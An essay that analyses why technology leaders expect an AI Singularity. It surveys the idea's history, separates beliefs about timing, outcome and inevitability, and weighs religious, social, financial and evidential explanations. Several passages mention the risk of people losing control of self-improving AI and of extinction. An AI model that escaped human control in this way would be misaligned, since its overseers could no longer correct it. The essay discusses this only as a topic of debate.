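# Belief in the Singularity: Who Holds It, Why, and Whether It Shapes AI Policy

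## What the belief is and what would count as evidence about it

The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence changes the world so fast and so deeply that nobody can foresee life beyond it. For decades the idea was discussed mainly by mathematicians, science fiction writers and futurists. By late 2026 people running the largest AI companies were telling the public that it was close. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on a podcast released on 6 December that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Two weeks earlier Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had written that superintelligence would arrive soon and that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of machines that improve themselves without restraint. Levent Alpoge of the AI company Anthropic had just announced a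 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, widely considered the hardest open problem in mathematics, which he had worked out with the company's model Claude (Giella 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a similar warning in September, arguing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was now helping to build its successors (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

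All three attached a call for restraint to the forecast. They expect roughly what Silicon Valley's boosters expect, and part of it frightens them.

### The terms

Mathematicians call a point a singularity when a quantity becomes infinite there, and physicists use the word for places where their equations break down. Applied to history, it is a loose metaphor. Sanders (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that it has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date. Altman's own usage has varied. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In July 2026, ABC News ran the headline *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*. By December, he was again describing it as about to happen.

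The mechanism most believers have in mind is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each round makes the next one faster. People in the industry now usually call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI, but they use the term for different degrees of it. When Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, he meant that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. Altman speaks of "full RSI" as a button that nobody has pushed yet. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, explains that this stricter sense requires models that build more powerful versions of themselves with no human involvement.

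Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) define it as AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence "across a range of different tasks", and they say they mean nothing more precise. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he describes as a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

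Superintelligence is a higher standard, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Speakers differ on how much more capable it must be. Wang feared a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field, while news reports often use the word for anything beyond human ability. Two executives who both expect "superintelligence soon" may therefore expect very different machines. Transformative AI is AI of any design that has a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, so a person can expect it without expecting AGI.

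### Where the idea came from

Fisher and Severini trace the idea back to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that the curve of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The word "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann, according to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam. In 1958, after von Neumann's death, Ulam recalled von Neumann saying that technology's ever faster progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Adams and von Neumann were both talking about technology in general, but in 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses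 any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

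In 1983, Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, published the first claim that the Singularity was inevitable. He was more certain of the event than of the route to it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". A decade later, in a paper for NASA, he named three mechanisms: steadily accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and the human desire for competitive advantage. The appeal to competition was new, and it is a claim about how people behave. Vinge argued that nobody will hold back because there is so much to gain from building superintelligence first.

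The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has called the Singularity our "destiny", gave the idea its best-known form, the law of accelerating returns. He began from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Kurzweil concedes that no single technology grows like this for ever, because each follows an S-curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat. But he argues that each technology builds on those before it and has a steeper S-curve, so the chain of S-curves adds up to steady exponential growth. He extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to fuse.

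Theodore Modis, whose measurements of complexity Kurzweil used, thinks the whole chain is one large S-curve with its bend still to come. A logistic S-curve, the usual kind, has the formula L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, r the growth rate and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint this is almost exactly L·e^(r(t − m)), a plain exponential. Early data therefore fit both curves and provide very little information about the ceiling, which is why the two have argued for years without a result. Kurzweil replies that he and Modis differ only over how long the curves take to level off. Modis has himself underestimated a ceiling. Using data from the early 2000s, he expected internet use to settle at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

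Neither curve contains a mathematical singularity, because an exponential is finite at every date. For a quantity to reach infinity at a particular time T, its percentage growth rate has to rise with the level already reached, as in dx/dt = kx², whose solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)). Kurzweil's law does not require such growth, but Good's argument could produce it if each gain in intelligence speeds up the next by enough.

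### Transformationalists and skeptics

Most public argument about AI is about whether it will help or harm. Fisher and Severini ask a prior question, whether AI will transform society at all, and sort people by their answer. "Transformationalists" think it will, while "skeptics" doubt that AI can live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing, based on how much uncertainty its members will tolerate.

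Strong transformationalists treat the transformation as certain. Vinge and Kurzweil are in this group. On this reading, so are Altman, who in 2021 called the coming future "unstoppable", and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Weak transformationalists, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think it likely. Bostrom made the forecast conditional on present trends continuing and superintelligence proving feasible. Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel endorsed his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Weak skeptics, such as Modis, accept long-range forecasting but dispute the growth curve behind this forecast. Strong skeptics think long-range forecasting is unsound, or at least a poor use of time. The philosopher Margaret Boden took that view, and the economist Daron Acemoglu refuses to estimate AI's effects more than ten years out.

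Three questions divide the camps, and Fisher and Severini think none of them has a scientific answer. The first is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone could recognise it if it did. The second is how long a period a forecast can reasonably cover, since Kurzweil's starts at the Big Bang and Acemoglu's covers only a decade. The third is what shape progress takes. For this they offer a small model that compares the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles that hold up everything depending on them. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates. If the two grow at the same rate, progress stays steady. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier, and the result is a Singularity. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which gives some support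 to the stagnation case.

The classification is useful, but the claim that evidence cannot settle these questions seems too strong. In January 2025, Fisher and Severini set out skeptical arguments, including Acemoglu's that a system which learns from human work will not do better than humans. The AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, which Landymore says has thrown mathematicians into disarray, counts directly against that argument. AI results can therefore inform this debate, even if they leave much of it unsettled. Proving theorems needs no laboratory, but Sanders reports that Altman acknowledged in December that experts disagree widely about how far AI can speed up biology, where experiments are slow and data are scarce.

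### Timing, outcome and inevitability

Fisher and Severini deliberately leave out whether the transformation would be good. Understanding technology leaders requires including that question, because "belief in the Singularity" combines three beliefs that a person can hold separately. A timing belief is about how soon and how suddenly the transformation will come. An outcome belief is about whether it will be good or bad for people. An inevitability belief is that it will come whatever governments or companies decide.

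Wang shows that a person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. He expects superintelligence soon, but he fears that people will lose control of it and accuses his own industry of "lazy thinking" for presenting it as inevitable. Amodei's timeline is just as short. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, under which AI becomes more capable as developers add computing power, held for another year or two. In the September essay, he raises both the prospect of curing most major diseases within five to ten years and the risk of losing control of AI systems.

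In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable", yet dismissed belief in inevitable doom as false and self-fulfilling. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was arguing that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", but that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. He seems to think powerful AI is more or less bound to arrive, but that how it turns out is still undecided.

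"Optimism" is an ambiguous word in this subject because it can describe what people expect machines to be able to do or how they feel about the future. An engineer who expects superintelligence in two years is optimistic about what machines will be able to do, but may dread it. A skeptic can be cheerful because she expects very little to happen. In a single interview, Altman said that people twenty or thirty years from now will not believe how bad life is today, but that his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go without harm was "not super-high". If a survey asks executives whether they are "optimistic about AI", nobody can tell which of these attitudes the answers measure.

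### From words to belief, and from belief to action

This section concerns the beliefs of the technology elite, meaning the founders, chief executives and major investors of technology companies. They set the budgets and decide when to release a model. Employees and researchers are a separate group, even when they agree with the elite. Wang counts as elite because he founded the data company Scale AI before he joined Meta. So does Ben Horowitz, the venture capitalist who co-hosted Altman's podcast interview. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI, counts as a researcher. Fisher and Severini observe that policymakers tend to defer to a single "AI expert community" made up of computer scientists, company leaders and think-tank staff. Much of the evidence is unreliable because it also combines these groups, and a poll of machine-learning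 researchers doesn't show what investors think.

To show that the belief matters, a researcher has to infer what these people believe from what they say, and then show that the belief affects what they do. Both steps are hard when the person is a leader with a stake in the forecast.

When inferring belief from words, it matters that a founder who says superintelligence is near is also describing the product. The forecast can attract money, talent and official permission, and so help bring about the predicted outcome, which makes it a performative expectation. Even a frightening forecast need not harm its author's interests. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before, were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei published his November essay. One morning's trading cannot show that the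 essay caused the rise, but the warning was not an obvious sacrifice.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, doubts that anyone can read the September essay neutrally. He expects admirers of Amodei to find responsible leadership in it and people who think him a huckster to find more hucksterism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) judges that Amodei means what he says and that Altman and Musk do not, although both had responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. His verdicts must differ because of what he already thinks of the speakers, so they are a poor measure of belief, even if this is a reasonable way to judge people.

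Statements that cut against the speaker's interest might deserve extra weight. Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said that he had come to support a cap on self-improvement with regret. But the cap would also bind his competitors, so supporting it may not cut against his interest. Karpf similarly argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic.

Linking belief to action is also hard, because one belief can justify opposite policies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman state a core belief that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If a belief can justify both building and limiting, a company doing either is weak evidence about whether its leaders hold that belief.

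Anthropic's decisions about its own pace provide a more concrete test. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the delay could grow. Anthropic also put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this absurdly little. In September he had compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Such a small step could mean that Amodei does not really believe his own warning, or equally that he believes it but thinks a company that stops alone will hand the lead to someone less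 careful, which is close to what he says.

Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. He is inferring a revealed belief, which is a belief judged from what people do with their money or time. This inference works only if a worried person would have waited. But Amodei maintains that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practice, and a worried person who believed that might well want the money from going public. Observers need to know a person's other beliefs before they can infer a belief from an action.

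None of this bears on whether the forecast is true, since Altman could be right or wrong whether or not he is sincere. The best evidence of what he and his peers believe comes from cases where the belief and the business interest would lead them to act differently, such as a letter that a founder wrote before there was a company to promote, or a decision that cost its maker money and won no praise.

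## Theories of why technology leaders expect a sudden transformation

If Altman, Amodei and their peers mostly mean what they say, why do they expect a sudden transformation when so many other clever, well-informed people do not? Writers offer five main explanations. The expectation may be religious hope in a secular form. Leaders may have absorbed it from an ideology or from the circles they moved in. Investors may reward people who forecast a transformation, whether or not it comes. Wealth and power may have made these leaders overconfident. Or they may work so closely with the technology that they can tell where it is heading.

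### Explaining a belief without judging it

Readers tend to take the first four answers as accusations and the last as a defence. Sociologists of science have a rule against this, the symmetry principle, which David Bloor set out in 1976. It holds that true and false beliefs both need a social explanation, and that researchers should look for the same kinds of cause behind each. Most people who correctly believe that smoking causes cancer have never examined the data, but trust doctors, teachers and warning labels. A researcher who attributes the beliefs she rejects to money or upbringing, and the ones she shares to evidence, has assumed which beliefs are justified before studying them. The rule also applies to skeptics, who have their own friends to please and reputations to protect.

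The genetic fallacy is the related mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. Thelot (2026) comes close to it in *The AI Apocalypse*. Thelot finds six steps in most stories about the end of the world: a spoiled present, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Warnings about AI fit all six, with the researcher who makes superintelligence safe as the rescuer. Thelot concludes that the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

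But Thelot's scheme also counts scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid as a rescue. Astronomers who had spotted a real asteroid would tell a story with the same structure, so the structure can't be used to tell true warnings from false ones. Thelot also mentions Wikipedia's list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, which is a better reason for doubt, although people can compile such a list only if the world has not ended.

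If someone would have believed in the Singularity whatever the evidence showed, their belief is no evidence that it is coming, though it may still come. So if religion, community, money or vanity fully explained what technology leaders expect, outsiders would have to ignore the leaders' confidence and examine the technology themselves.

### Religion

The historian David F. Noble gave the religious explanation its best-known form in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He began with what inventors believed, whereas most historians explain inventions by material circumstances. He granted that inventors wanted utility, power and profit, but thought they also had "spiritual yearnings for supernatural redemption", as quoted in The New York Review of Books. His history begins in the ninth century with the philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who taught that practising the mechanical arts was a means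 of salvation.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, applied the argument to AI in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He examined popular science books on robotics and AI and found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in them: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation that people will receive purified bodies so that they can live there. In the science books, a mind copied into a machine replaces the purified body.

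In this theory, a person absorbs a religious story in which history ends in rescue, then loses the faith but still expects the rescue. Technology seems to offer much of what the faith offered, including an escape from death, without requiring belief in God. The person accepts the forecast on weaker evidence than they would demand for a less exciting one. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian, describes their own life in these terms. After leaving the evangelical Christianity of their childhood, Torres took up transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of body and mind through technology. Torres, who later became one of the movement's fiercest critics, told Religion News Service that it had filled "a religion-shaped hole" (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, 2026). Bucar (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* that tech leaders'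 eschatology, meaning their beliefs about the end of history, is also shaping how they develop AI behind closed doors.

The usual reply to the claim that belief in the Singularity comes from Christianity is that two stories can look alike because the same wishes produced both. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, compares AI's visionaries with the alchemists who won the support of Renaissance monarchs, and quotes a novelist's remark that "in every age" alchemists dreamed of being rich and young forever and never dying. If people have this dream in every age, it can be explained without Christianity.

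Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that people may have wanted better technology anyway and found religious reasons for it afterwards. In a Christian culture, inventors who could not show that true religion supported their work risked being suspected of worldliness, or even magic.

In ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci traces the salvation that science and technology promise back to Christian theology. Proving that today's technology leaders inherited their forecast of a sudden transformation this way would require showing who learned what from whom, or at least that founders from Christian cultures find that forecast more appealing than founders from elsewhere. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion reaches a similar forecast without a theological premise.

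Striking quotations are weak evidence of why technology leaders expect a sudden transformation. Elon Musk told an interviewer that "Money won't matter in 2036". Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, first took this for an economic forecast, then decided it was a preacher's vision of the lion lying down with the lamb. He also cites Peter Thiel's description of Musk as "a grandmaster of sales". The remark can therefore be read as prophecy, salesmanship or a literal prediction, and anyone who counts religious words in leaders' texts will face the same ambiguity.

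The dates believers predict are a more promising test of the religious explanation. If religion is the main cause, believers of every age should expect the Singularity within their own lifetimes, because it can't save them if they die first. When a predicted date passes, they should choose a later one and keep believing. They should also spend money on staying alive until the Singularity comes. Religion News Service reports that Altman has invested tens of millions of dollars in longevity research, but a rich person with no religious feeling might do the same if he thought progress in biology was about to speed up.

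### Ideology and community

People also pick up expectations from their friends, colleagues and reading, without any spiritual need. *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) describes a loose alliance of writers, hackers, capitalists and artists on the American West Coast who combined the free spirit of the hippies with the business zeal of the yuppies. They were united by a faith that information technology would liberate people and bring about a digital utopia where, in the essay's words, "everybody will be both hip and rich". The essay also argues that they contradicted themselves by being both libertarians, who prize individual choice, and technological determinists, who think that technology follows a course nobody chooses. Silicon Valley's boosters dismissed Barbrook and Cameron as "looney lefties".

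Determinism explains well why people believe the transformation is inevitable: if technology follows its own course, no government can stop it. It explains their beliefs about timing less well, because the same ideology suited the early internet and most products since. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a clear example of the Californian Ideology, and his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) calls slowing AI down a form of murder. Yet Ozy Brennan, a Bay Area writer, told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative only in the way the internet was.

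Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres trace the belief to a narrower set of communities they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The Extropians of the 1990s were the first organised transhumanists. Singularitarians focus on the intelligence explosion, and Cosmists also envisage settling and re-engineering the universe. Rationalists, a community around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to reason better. Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermists hold that the far future matters enormously in ethics.

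In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalls that the acronym began as shorthand when they and Gebru were writing a paper about influential figures in AI and kept having to list each one's affiliations. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and his institute had shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation.

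The 2024 paper has two parts, one about values and one about a network of people. The part about values concerns eugenics. According to the summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, the ideals behind much of the drive to build AGI grew out of twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and the old racism, ableism and sexism survive in the movement. Torres sets out the steps in the Truthdig conversation. Early eugenicists tried to improve the population by influencing who had children. From the 1970s, genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering individuals directly. Transhumanists then asked why anyone should stop at the best possible human beings when they could create a superior species, and some of the first people to write about AGI wanted it for that purpose.

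Even if all of this is right, eugenics cannot explain why technology leaders expect a transformation soon. This history describes what people want, and someone could want a posthuman species but expect it to take five hundred years.

One theory is that technology leaders pick up the expectation from their social network. People in these circles hear early on, from friends they respect, that superintelligence may be near, and they discuss it until it seems normal. Some of them start or fund AI companies and hire others who already take the idea seriously. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got "many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, and effective altruist donors were among Anthropic's first backers. Torres's *TESCREAL* dates the movement's great influence in Silicon Valley from about 2015.

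The people whom the acronym describes have responded. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan concedes that Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Andreessen, who wants to speed it up, share assumptions that most people would find odd, such as that the future will get very strange very quickly. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice that both parties want citizens to choose their leaders by voting, and would need the term "liberal democracy" to understand their disagreement.

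Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as holding all of them, when many effective altruists worry about AI but reject transhumanism. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a Cosmist. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence, told Religion News Service that the concept is highly polemical and leaves out the strands of AI's history that don't fit it. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that the idea is new and being used by more and more writers.

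Torres maintains that "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and "accelerationists" such as Andreessen belong to one group, because they want the same future in space and differ only over whether AGI will kill everyone first. That may describe their hopes fairly. But if Brennan is right about Andreessen, the group includes people who do not expect a Singularity, so membership alone cannot produce the expectation. The community explanation is stronger when it relies on particular friendships, teachers and funders rather than the seven-part label. Brennan has been to parties where about half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Those guests disagree about what they should do, but all assume the stakes are enormous.

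If community is the main cause, belief should follow social ties more closely than wealth or technical knowledge. For example, two equally good engineers should hold different beliefs if they met different people in their twenties. But selection could produce the same pattern, because people who already believed in superintelligence had the most reason to seek out Yudkowsky's forum. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what members thought before they joined.

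### Forecasts that raise money

Some sociologists study the effects of forecasts and ignore what forecasters privately think. A founder cannot prove that an unbuilt technology will work, and an investor cannot calculate the odds. The economic sociologist Jens Beckert argued that in such cases people act on "fictional expectations", stories about the future that they use in place of knowledge. The story attracts money, which pays for staff and computers. Rivals see the spending and feel they must match it. By then the spending itself looks like evidence that something big is coming, which makes the next forecast easier to believe. Expectations that influence events in this way are called performative.

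*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes the "deep hype" around AGI from ordinary hype. Ordinary hype is short-lived: it surrounds a particular product, makes investors fear missing their chance, and collapses if the product disappoints. Deep hype rests on the promise that civilisation will be transformed at some unspecified date. Nobody can check that promise yet, so it never clearly fails and funding continues.

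Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine kinds of uncertainty that leave the promise of AGI open-ended. Four concern what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. This vagueness helps companies raise money, because a company that promises "general" intelligence can change its product without giving up the promise, whereas one that promises a better form of insulin fails if the insulin does not work. When Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition, they reportedly agreed that AGI would be achieved once it generated at least $100 billion in profits.

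Venture capital is central to Belsunces Gonçalves's account because its investors speculate in four ways at once. They imagine future markets, finance companies that make no profit, bet on devices that do not exist yet, and claim an ethical role as guardians of humanity's survival. He adds that they encourage founders to overpromise, which the possible returns may explain. An investor who thinks a founder has a one in 200 chance of being right still expects to get back five times the money if success would multiply the stake a thousandfold. Such an investor has good reason to fund the founder and repeat the forecast to others while thinking it almost certainly false.

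The argument is weakest where it assumes that AGI is infeasible. Belsunces Gonçalves writes at one point that AGI is a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", although elsewhere he says only that experts dispute its feasibility. Explaining the forecasts by their falsehood breaks the symmetry principle, and later events have weakened the assumption. He wrote that deep hype often delivers no tangible progress, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpoge worked out with Claude, announced in November 2026, is tangible progress.

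A forecast that influences investment need not be false, and the investment can help make it come true. Chipmakers planned their factories around Moore's law for decades, which is partly why it held for so long. Similarly, a company that raises money by promising a technology can use the money to develop it.

Belsunces Gonçalves's account explains what leaders say better than what they think. Leaders may persuade themselves by repeating the pitch, but he analyses public statements, so he cannot tell whether they do. He suggests that shifting predictions of AGI's arrival often reflect funding cycles. This is a good hypothesis, and researchers could test it by comparing the dates of forecasts and funding rounds. If fundraising is the main cause, bold forecasts should cluster just before companies need money, staff or permission, and leaders should sound more cautious in private than in public.

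Some testimony contradicts the theory that technology leaders exaggerate for investors. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press "to sound sensible", but that he heard the same people express fear privately. Some readers still suspected a publicity stunt. Coxon is only one witness, and he was describing fear rather than predicted dates, but people who exaggerate for investors should not be more alarmed in private.

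### Wealth and power

Success might also produce the belief. If 10,000 founders each stake everything on an exponentially growing business three times, with a one in ten chance of success each time, about ten of them will win all three bets. Those ten become the technology elite, and their experience seems to show that people who doubt exponential growth are wrong. The other 9,990 have reason to be more skeptical, but few people ask for their predictions. Once a founder is rich, he spends his days among employees, investors and admirers who have reasons to agree with him. The forecast also flatters him, because if AI will decide the fate of humanity, he is one of the most important people who ever lived rather than just a successful businessman.

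The religion scholars J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen argue similarly in The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* that quasi-religious talk about AI helps the "barons of digital capitalism" present their power as part of the order of things and persuade everyone else that resistance is futile. They offer this as an interpretation and do not compare richer believers with poorer ones. Good and Vinge arrived at the idea without great wealth, but wealth might make a person surer of it, and surer that he should be in charge when the transformation comes. If so, a founder's confidence should grow with his fortune, and he should be more confident than his own engineers, who know at least as much about the machines.

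According to a cruder but more popular version of the argument, executives talk about AI destroying humanity because this makes their products sound powerful and delays regulation. Adam Becker, a physicist and author quoted by Religion News Service, thinks that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who predict that it will solve every problem. He thinks most of the technology experts who invoke such scenarios are grifters, and that the sincere ones help the industry by accident.

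The companies with the most to gain from AI have mostly played down its dangers, which counts against the theory that predictions of doom are marketing. At the end of 2024 nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only one of their leaders who had said outright that AI might wipe out humanity. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Nvidia's chips train most large models, and its market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was no different from the way microwaves work.

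Some executives were partial exceptions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2023 that humanity might one day lose control of the technology, and Microsoft's chief technology officer signed a public statement that year about the risk of extinction. But Zuckerberg evidently thought such warnings were bad for business. The journalist Cade Metz reports that he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone his warnings down, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

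This counts heavily against the crude version, but not against a subtler one in which the benefit of talking about danger depends on the company's position. A young laboratory that needs attention and idealistic recruits may gain from such talk, while a large company facing regulators loses by it. Altman's record fits this version. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023, when his company was famous, he said that he did not think everyone would go extinct. His 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction. An honest change of mind would fit the same record. By December 2026, when his company was larger than ever, he was calling for limits again. Self-interest can explain that too, since the limits would bind his rivals, but a theory that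 fits both the silence and the warning explains little.

The test also doesn't address half of the self-interest theory, because it concerns only the outcome belief. Executives who dismissed extinction readily promised a transformation. In a 2023 interview, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that he was not at all worried about AGI "showing up, or showing up fast", and that AI might be bigger than the industrial revolution. Executives who simply wanted to sell AI would be expected to say the same.

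### Evidence

Believers mostly say they based their view on evidence, and their reasoning predates the current AI boom. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, which scientists understood fairly well. He then used Moore's law to project when that much computing power would become affordable, and concluded that human-level AI would probably arrive in the 2020s. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who knew this argument, forecast a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028. OpenAI published its research on scaling laws in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022. People who had accepted the extrapolation saw ChatGPT as roughly on schedule, though it surprised most others.

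Moravec may have been right for the wrong reasons, and a fair judgement of his method has to include the forecasters who named other dates and were wrong. But the explanation has grown stronger since its critics wrote. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* objected that companies presented AGI as the next big step "with little proof, beyond speculation". AI has since produced mathematical proofs, which are evidence beyond speculation. They don't establish that a Singularity is coming, but leaders who expected machines to become very capable very quickly have so far been more accurate than people who thought current methods were a dead end.

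People inside the companies also see models before the public does. *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026) recounts that when Coxon resigned, two former colleagues backed him in a personal capacity. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of extinction this decade above 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who works on methods for supervising AI there, added that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed.

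Working closely with AI does not clearly qualify someone to predict its effects, however. People who thought AI was overrated had less reason to join Anthropic, so alarm among its staff may partly reflect who applied. All three men are also researchers, and a venture capitalist who repeats their view has no more direct knowledge of the technology than a well-read journalist. Researchers can also know what a model can do without knowing how quickly hospitals, courts and factories will change because of it. Gilman reports a critic's jibe that Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent had no particular basis.

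The performance of large language models also came too late to have convinced Altman, who wrote his warning in 2015, five years before the scaling laws and seven before ChatGPT. He had Good's argument and extrapolations like Moravec's, and he knew people who took both seriously. The evidence can explain why the belief spread so widely after 2022 and why its holders became more confident. Community is the more likely cause for those who held the belief early, as most founders of the leading companies did.

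If evidence is the main cause of the belief, setbacks should lengthen people's timelines as readily as successes shorten them. Outsiders with no money at stake should move towards the insiders' view once they have used the same models, and leaders should say roughly the same in private as in public.

### Telling the explanations apart

All five causes could influence the same person. Someone might hear of the Singularity from friends, like the idea because he is afraid of dying, raise a billion dollars by describing it to investors, and then start to see evidence for it in his own models. A quotation from him will rarely show which cause mattered most. Comparing different people, or the same people at different times, is more likely to show this because the explanations predict different results for those comparisons.

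| If the main cause is | Who should believe | When belief should change | How believers should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | People who want what the forecast promises, especially those who have lost a faith or dread death | Hardly at all; when a date passes they choose a later one, still within their own lifetimes | Pay for longevity research or for freezing their bodies; try to convert others |
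| Ideology and community | People with friends, teachers or funders in a few particular circles, whether rich or not | After contact with the circle, often before they have a company or a fortune | Hire and fund from the circle; hold to the belief even when it costs them |
| Forecasts that raise money | Founders and investors who need outside capital, talent or permission | Forecasts grow bolder before funding rounds and political decisions | Promise more in public than they do in private; make few plans that depend on the forecast |
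| Wealth and power | The most successful founders, more than their own engineers | After each success, as their fortunes grow | Claim a personal role in guiding the transformation; discount critics |
| Evidence | People who use the strongest models first, including outsiders with nothing to gain | With results, in both directions, and among insiders first | Say the same in private and in public; make forecasts that others can check; revise plans when trends change |

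## The historical record: how the idea reached investors and company founders

The explanations disagree about what should come first. If people picked up the belief from friends and reading, the belief should come first. If success produced the belief, the fortune should come first, and if the belief is mainly a way to raise money, the need for capital should. Old emails, mailing-list posts and company filings are good evidence because the people who wrote them did not yet know how things would turn out. These documents can establish who was in touch with whom, in what order, and what reasons people gave at the time. Later interviews are weaker evidence, since people who have succeeded may remember being surer than they were.

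### Mailing lists, an institute and a brand

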